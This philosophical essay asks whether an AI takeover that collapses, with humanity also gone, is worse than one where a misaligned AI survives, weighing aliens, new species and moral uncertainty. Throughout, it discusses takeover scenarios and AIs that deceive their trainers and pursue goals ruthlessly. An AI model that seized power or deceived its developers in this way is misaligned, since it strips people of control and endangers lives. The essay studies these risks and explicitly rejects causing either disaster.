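Each row uses the first row's assumptions except where the table shows a change. Changing the assumptions can easily remove the factor of three, but the collapse is still the smaller loss in six of the eight rows. The exceptions are the row where nobody comes and the row where the visitors are terrible.

There is a good case that no aliens will come. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* starts from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations by multiplying factors such as how often life begins on a suitable planet. Some factors are uncertain by many powers of ten. Using a single best guess for each factor can easily give a galaxy full of aliens, but allowing for the full uncertainty leaves a large probability that there are few or none. This analysis doesn't use the self-indication assumption,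 which many philosophers reject, partly because it would make us almost sure that the universe is crowded before we had made any astronomical observations.

Finnveden favors a different theory, on which our existence doesn't make aliens more probable. But if civilizations are common, many people like us face the same choices, so our decisions have more copies and more total effect. Someone who accepts this theory can think that we are probably alone and still act as if aliens were common. This affects how we should divide our efforts between preventing AI takeover and preventing other disasters. It doesn't make aliens any more likely to arrive after a particular collapse, so it is less reassuring about how bad that collapse would be. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* later built a fuller model that works through several of these theories, which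 is sensible because so much depends on which one is chosen.

Nate Soares gave odds of four to one that if humanity could never build superintelligence, an alien species or an AI built by one would eventually overpower humanity. That implies at least an 80% chance that aliens or their AI would reach Earth. If the survivors of a mutual collapse rebuilt everything except AI, they might still lose the Earth to an AI built by aliens.

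### What an alien civilization would be worth

Humans evolved to like play and learning because both were useful, and the same pressures might give aliens similar tastes. One participant in the wider debate thought that handing the universe to aliens would keep 50 to 90% of the value of human control. The same person made the guess of 10 to 30% for a misaligned AI mentioned earlier. They would also have been fairly happy with dogs bred or engineered to be as intelligent as people. Their main worry was that aliens might be sadistic or lack empathy.

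If aliens fill 70% of the space, these judgments make a mutual collapse worth between 0.35 and 0.63, which is better than the surviving AI even at its best. But with middle values of 70% for aliens and 20% for the AI, the collapse is better only if there is more than about a 41% chance that the universe is as crowded as Finnveden's model suggests.

A critic found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs, because AIs learn from human writing and companies try hard to give them good values, whereas nobody has tried to make aliens like us. The reply was that the comparison includes only AIs that seize power. Such an AI has probably learned to deceive its trainers and pursue its goals ruthlessly, so its developers' efforts must have failed. That is a fair point, but the aliens who reach our part of space will also be a selected group. They will be the ones who chose to expand, and some of them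 will be AIs that destroyed their makers. If half of all expanding civilizations were worthless for that reason, the average value of aliens would fall by half.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect replacements to be worse than humans on average, because they think what we would value after long reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain. Several people who read a draft disagreed, because they expected their considered values not to depend on being human. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's calculation, a non-human civilization has less good and less bad than a human one, and a less favorable ratio of good to bad.

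Suppose a human future would contain 3 units of good and 1 of bad, for a net value of 2. Suppose also that a replacement would contain half as much good and bad in total, with a ratio of good to bad half as favorable, or 1.5 to 1. It would then contain 1.2 units of good and 0.8 of bad, for a net value of 0.4. If there is a 50% chance that a replacement appears, the empty world has an expected value of 0.2, a tenth of the human future's value. If the replacement's ratio were only a third as favorable as the human one, its good and bad would cancel out.

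Suppose instead that a human future would contain 1 unit of good and 2 of bad, so that extinction seems to prevent a net harm of 1. With the same discounts, the replacement would do a net harm of 0.9, or 0.45 after allowing for the 50% chance that no replacement appears. Extinction then prevents only about half as much harm as it seemed to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that people who are pessimistic about humanity should be less relaxed about its extinction, since whoever replaced us would probably be worse.

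This also changes the ranking for people with suffering-focused views. An unconscious AI that filled our part of space would keep out aliens who might bring wild animals or suffering workers with them. On these views, the AI's survival could be better than a collapse that left the same stars to a cruel civilization.

Some people would leave room for aliens even if the aliens' values were very different from ours. They reason that distant civilizations face the same choice and probably think about it in similar ways. If we take care not to build something that would block others, that is evidence that other civilizations are doing the same, including those whose values we share. This argument depends on a controversial theory of decision-making, and it gives us a reason to prevent a takeover, not to think that any particular aliens would do good.

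### Whether a surviving AI would keep others out

The threefold result depends on the assumption that an AI takeover would keep everyone else out of our part of space. One critic doubted that anyone should be more than 90% sure of such a claim about the world after an AI catastrophe. The familiar scenario is a single superintelligence that spreads outward, but humans could also lose control gradually to many systems, and it is hard to say whether those systems would ever leave the solar system. An expanding alien civilization might also be stronger than the AI, or trade with it. If the AI had only a 50% chance of keeping aliens out, the loss if it survived would be 0.65 instead of 1 on the reader's assumptions, and the factor of three would fall to about two.

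A surviving AI could do damage beyond the space it claimed. In Finnveden's model, aliens already own most of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrives, so the AI would have many neighbors. It might fight them or threaten things they care about, whereas a collapsed AI is no danger to anyone on other planets.

Mutual collapse may help explain why we see no sign of aliens. Robin Hanson proposed a *Great Filter*, at least one very unlikely step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads across the galaxy. Some people suggest that the filter is still ahead of us and that AI is part of it. The usual objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers would itself spread through space, so we should see AIs instead, but an AI that collapsed soon afterwards would leave nothing to see. There is no evidence that any civilization has ended this way, and many other explanations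 fit equally well. But if many do, fewer will be left to settle space in humanity's place.

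## Comparing the outcomes with numbers

People who disagree about which outcome is worse often disagree about several things at once, and a formula can separate them. Give the value 1 to a future in which people stay in control and settle the space within their reach, and the value 0 to a reachable universe that stays empty. The long-run value of mutual collapse is then

*r* + (1 − *r*)[*e* · *v* + (1 − *e*) · *a* · *w*].

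Here *r* is the chance that human survivors recover fully. If they don't, *e* is the chance that a new intelligent species evolves on Earth, and *v* is the value of what follows if it does. If no new species evolves either, aliens take a share *a* of the space that humans would have settled, and *w* is how well they use it compared with humans. A persisting AI successor is better than mutual collapse only if its value on this scale is higher than the sum.

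### A worked example

Suppose the AI kills everyone before it collapses, so *r* is 0. Let *e* be 0.3, *v* 0.5, *a* 0.7 and *w* 0.5. These inputs are illustrations rather than estimates. The new species contributes 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, and the aliens contribute (1 − 0.3) × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.245. The sum is 0.395, so the AI's civilization must be worth more than about 40% of a human one for the AI's survival to be better than its collapse.

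The value of *v* can be about 0.5 even if newcomers have only a 23% chance of reaching the stars, like the preindustrial survivors described earlier, because aliens could still come if the newcomers failed. If newcomers who succeed do as well as humans, *v* is 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.35, which is about 0.5.

Christiano's guess of 25% for an unaligned AI is below this threshold, and so is a 10% chance of a conscious civilization half as good as ours. If an AI civilization is worth about as much as a human one, as Barnett thinks it could be, its value is well above the threshold.

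The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Value of mutual collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.395 |
| No new species and no aliens (*e* = 0, *a* = 0) | 0 |
| No aliens (*a* = 0) | 0.15 |
| No new species (*e* = 0) | 0.35 |
| Aliens do half as much harm as humans would do good (*w* = −0.5) | −0.095 |
| Survivors have a 23% chance of full recovery (*r* = 0.23) | 0.53 |
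| Survivors have a 50% chance (*r* = 0.5) | 0.70 |
| Survivors have a 90% chance (*r* = 0.9) | 0.94 |

If nothing would replace humanity, any AI civilization with positive value is better than the collapse. If cruel aliens would come, even an AI civilization with no value is better, provided it keeps them out. If people survive with a 23% chance of recovery, the AI civilization must be worth more than half as much as a human one to be better than the collapse.

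The chance of recovery matters most. In the worked example, raising *r* by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the sum, while raising *e* by 0.1 adds only 0.015, because the new species would mostly take space that aliens would have used anyway. So how easily intelligence evolves again on Earth makes little difference unless the universe is otherwise nearly empty.

The inputs *e* and *a* are also correlated. If intelligence evolves easily, both are probably high, and if it is very rare, both are low. Multiplying their averages therefore gives a slightly wrong answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that *e* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.9, and a 50% chance that *e* is 0 and *a* is 0.5. The averages are the same as in the example, but the expected value of the collapse is 0.365 instead of 0.395.

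### How each view ranks the two outcomes

| View | Which outcome is usually worse | What would reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Mutual collapse, because it probably kills more people | A surviving AI that kills as many people, or kills them more painfully |
| Further-loss view that counts only humans | The surviving AI, if it leaves no free people | A low *r*, together with an AI that lets people live well |
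| Total view, AI civilization about as good as a human one | Mutual collapse | An AI civilization worth less than the sum, which is easiest if *r* is high |
| Total view, AI civilization worth 25% of a human one | The surviving AI | An *r* near zero and few or bad aliens (*a* · *w* below about 0.14) |
| Only conscious lives count, and the AI is probably unconscious | The surviving AI | *r*, *e* and *a* all near zero, or a chance of AI lives far better than ours |
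| Strict suffering-focused view | The surviving AI | An AI that is very unlikely to be conscious, and a high *a* |

The last row needs a different scale because, on a strict suffering-focused view, a human future is worse than an empty universe. Here, one unit of harm is the suffering in a human future. If newcomers and aliens would each cause half as much in the same space, the worked example gives 0.395 units after a collapse. On Tomasik's invented numbers, a misaligned AI would cause about 0.92 units, so the collapse is clearly better. But if the AI has only a 10% chance of producing much consciousness, the expected suffering it causes falls to 0.09 units. Its survival is then better, even on this view, because it keeps newcomers and aliens out.

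### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the people who die. Including them would hardly change the result if 1 stands for 10²³ lives, but the size of that change doesn't measure how terrible it would be to kill everyone. Anyone who uses the formula has to judge the deaths, and the way people die, separately. The formula also assigns no value to the lives of survivors who farm for a hundred thousand years and never rebuild, although those lives would matter to the people living them.

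Delay is easier to include in the calculation. If a new species took a billion years to appear, about 17% of the now reachable universe would be out of its reach, but the sum in the worked example would fall only from 0.395 to 0.37. For someone who discounts the future by 3% a year, however, anything the new species did would have no noticeable weight.

A harder problem is that the formula assumes twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. The average view, on which only average welfare matters, denies this. On that view, a huge AI civilization with slightly below-average lives would make the world worse. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that many non-additive views agree with some additive view when there is a large enough background population that our choices don't affect. If there are enough animals and aliens whose lives we can't change, adding new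 lives barely moves the overall average, and the average view counts the addition as good whenever the new lives are better than that average. If most background lives are wretched, even an AI civilization with mediocre lives could count in favor of the AI's survival.

### The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

In 2025 Maxime Riché proposed the *Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, which holds that little value is lost if humanity never settles space, because other civilizations would take most of the resources humanity would have used and use them about as well. Riché estimates that they would take 84% of those resources and, somewhat cautiously, that they would use them 90% as well. By these estimates, a collapse that neither humanity nor the AI survives is worth about 75% of a human future (0.84 × 0.90), assuming no new intelligent species arises on Earth.

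The 84% comes from *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, which uses the Center on Long-Term Risk's model of expanding aliens. Finnveden's older model gives 64%. Both figures depend on *evidential decision theory*, which treats a choice as evidence about the choices of others who think alike. Under *causal decision theory*, which counts only a choice's effects, the claim about resources is mostly wrong. Both figures are therefore guides to decisions rather than forecasts.

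The 90% rests on an argument from ignorance. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that aliens are more constrained than people think, and that we know too little to depart from the assumption that humanity is typical. It doesn't claim that aliens would share our values. Riché's 80% range for the quality of alien civilizations runs from a quarter of ours to twice ours. Riché's calculations also assume that a misaligned AI would produce nothing of value, as a middle position between people who expect good from such an AI and people who expect harm. But if we know that little about aliens, we can hardly know that a misaligned AI would produce nothing of value.

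During the *Existential Choices Symposium*, a written online discussion in March 2025, a participant asked whether building and releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting aliens take over. Riché replied that aliens have their own chance of aligning their AI. The participant also objected that people today can steer humanity's future but not the aliens', which matters if the best futures are far better than mediocre ones.

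Riché then estimates how much good four idealized interventions would do for the same effort, assuming that probabilities near 50% are easiest to change. In the optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, an aligned civilization always reaches space, and a misaligned AI does so half the time. The last column uses the same formulas for a world where mutual collapse, or something like it, stops 90% of misaligned AIs from reaching space.

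| Intervention | Nobody replaces humanity | Others recover 75% of the value | Others recover 75%, and 90% of misaligned AIs never reach space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction by nuclear or biological weapons | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Making a misaligned AI less likely to reach space | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Making whichever civilization reaches space from Earth more likely to be aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
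| Dividing the effort between alignment and making sure that some civilization reaches space | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

In Riché's pessimistic scenario, where the chance of alignment is only 1%, the scores are at least ten times lower, but alignment still ranks first.

Under the hypothesis, preventing extinction looks much less important, and keeping misaligned AIs out of space becomes worthwhile. Mutual collapse weakens both conclusions. If most misaligned AIs collapse, a civilization that reaches space from Earth has a 91% chance of being aligned. Improving that civilization then matters less and making sure it exists matters more, so the four interventions are nearly equal in value.

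Riché recognizes that many misaligned AIs might never reach space, partly because developers will often train AIs not to put their own survival first. Wars between AIs might also last only milliseconds, leaving the AIs too little time to think. In Riché's model, a quarter of the value of humanity's future is lost if the AI collapses, because this leaves space to others, and all of it is lost if the AI spreads through space. Riché considers whether preventing takeovers by early, weak AIs could do harm, because a later AI might survive and keep aliens out, but thinks this is fairly unlikely.

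That conclusion would depend heavily on misaligned AIs being worthless. Suppose instead that any misaligned AI, whether built by humans or aliens, creates a civilization worth *m*. In the optimistic scenario, mutual collapse is better than the AI's survival if *m* is below two thirds. In the pessimistic scenario, it is better only if *m* is below about 6%, because most of the aliens who took the empty space would be misaligned AIs too.

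### Acting without knowing which view is right

Someone who finds several of these views plausible needs a way to combine them. Following only the most plausible view is simple but can go badly wrong. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a person who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions of it, and 10% sure of egoism. Egoism is then the most plausible single theory, and following it may require doing something the person is 90% sure is wrong. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem but ignores how much is at stake according to each theory.

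The leading alternative is to *maximize expected choiceworthiness*. The agent scores every option under each theory, weights each score by the probability of that theory, and chooses the option with the highest total. This requires a common scale, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. Greaves and Ord note in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that a theory that ranks all the options equally has no influence on the choice, even if it is 99.9% likely to be true. If everyone dies in both cases and in the same way, views that count only human losses rank mutual collapse and a surviving AI equally. Someone almost certain of such a view would therefore have to decide between the two using whatever other view they still took slightly seriously.

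Views with astronomical stakes can also outweigh views on which the choice does matter. Greaves and Ord consider giving up 0.1% of the present generation's welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity can otherwise expect another million years, the stakes are 99 times as high on the total view as on a view that counts only people who already exist, so the total view outweighs the other even if it is only about 1% as likely to be true. In their example of settling 100,000 planets, it needs to be only about one hundred-millionth as likely.

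The effect is much stronger here. Suppose a mutual collapse kills everyone, while a surviving AI kills half of humanity and builds a civilization worth 25% of a human one. On an equivalence view, the surviving AI is better because about four billion fewer people die. On the total view, the collapse in the worked example is better by 0.145 of a human future, or 1.45 × 10²² lives. Now suppose someone weights each view by its probability and counts a life equally on both. They would favor the collapse, despite the four billion extra deaths, even if they thought the total view was only one 3.5-trillionth as likely to be true as the equivalence view.

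Swamping doesn't settle the ranking either, because more than one view has astronomical stakes. Someone might be 90% confident in a total view on which the AI's survival is better by 0.1 of the value of a human future, and 10% confident in a suffering-focused view on which it is worse by the full value of one. The expected values are 0.09 in favor of survival and 0.10 against, so survival is slightly worse in expectation, even though the view that favors it is more plausible. A small change in the probabilities or the values would reverse the result.

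*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. One room contains a person in immediate danger, and the other has an even chance of containing four people. A utilitarian theory scores saving the one person at −2 and trying the other room at −1. A theory of strict duty scores them at −1,000 and −10,000. The robot is 99% confident in the utilitarian theory, but when the scores are weighted by its confidence in each theory, the totals are about −12 and −101, so it saves the one person, as strict duty recommends.

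One proposal is to rank options by the weighted median of their scores, a rule that is provably not fanatical. But the median has the opposite fault, because a bare majority of slight preferences can outweigh a minority view that sees a catastrophe. Another proposal is to cap the value any theory can assign. Baker (2024) replies in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that a theory with no cap, such as the total view, still dominates unless the agent is certain that it is false. Rescaling the theories so that each has equal influence prevents domination, but Baker argues that it also makes the method insensitive to the actual stakes.

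Newberry and Ord prefer a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. A delegate who doesn't care what happens after humanity's death could trade votes on that question for stronger protection of people alive now. This seems more sensible than letting the answer depend on a theory with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. Most delegates would also support putting the most effort into preventing both disasters, since either is much worse than a good human future on every view covered here except the pro-extinctionist ones.

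### Ranking two disasters is not a reason to cause one

Someone can think that mutual collapse would be better than a lasting AI and still hold that it would be monstrous to bring that collapse about. Similarly, a doctor may think that one fatal disease is worse than another without having any reason to infect a patient with the milder one. Greaves and Ord stress that the total view is only a theory of which outcomes are better. It is compatible with strict limits on what people may do to others, even to produce the best outcome.

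Preventing both outcomes also gains more than replacing one with the other. In the worked example, with an AI civilization worth 25%, moving one percentage point of probability from a surviving AI to mutual collapse gains 0.00145 of a human future. Moving it from mutual collapse to continued human control gains 0.00605, about four times as much, and moving it from a surviving AI to human control gains 0.0075. The first gain becomes a loss if few aliens would come, so anyone who caused a collapse to obtain it would be risking billions of lives on a guess about aliens. The other two gains would remain large even if few aliens came.

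Some policies make sense whichever disaster is worse. For example, keeping AI dependent on human workers would make a takeover more likely to end in collapse, which someone who fears a lasting AI might welcome. But the better reason for the policy is that it gives an AI with long-term goals a strong motive not to attack people. If the policy also made reckless AIs more likely to kill people before they collapsed, that would be a serious drawback even for someone who prefers an empty world to one with a surviving AI.
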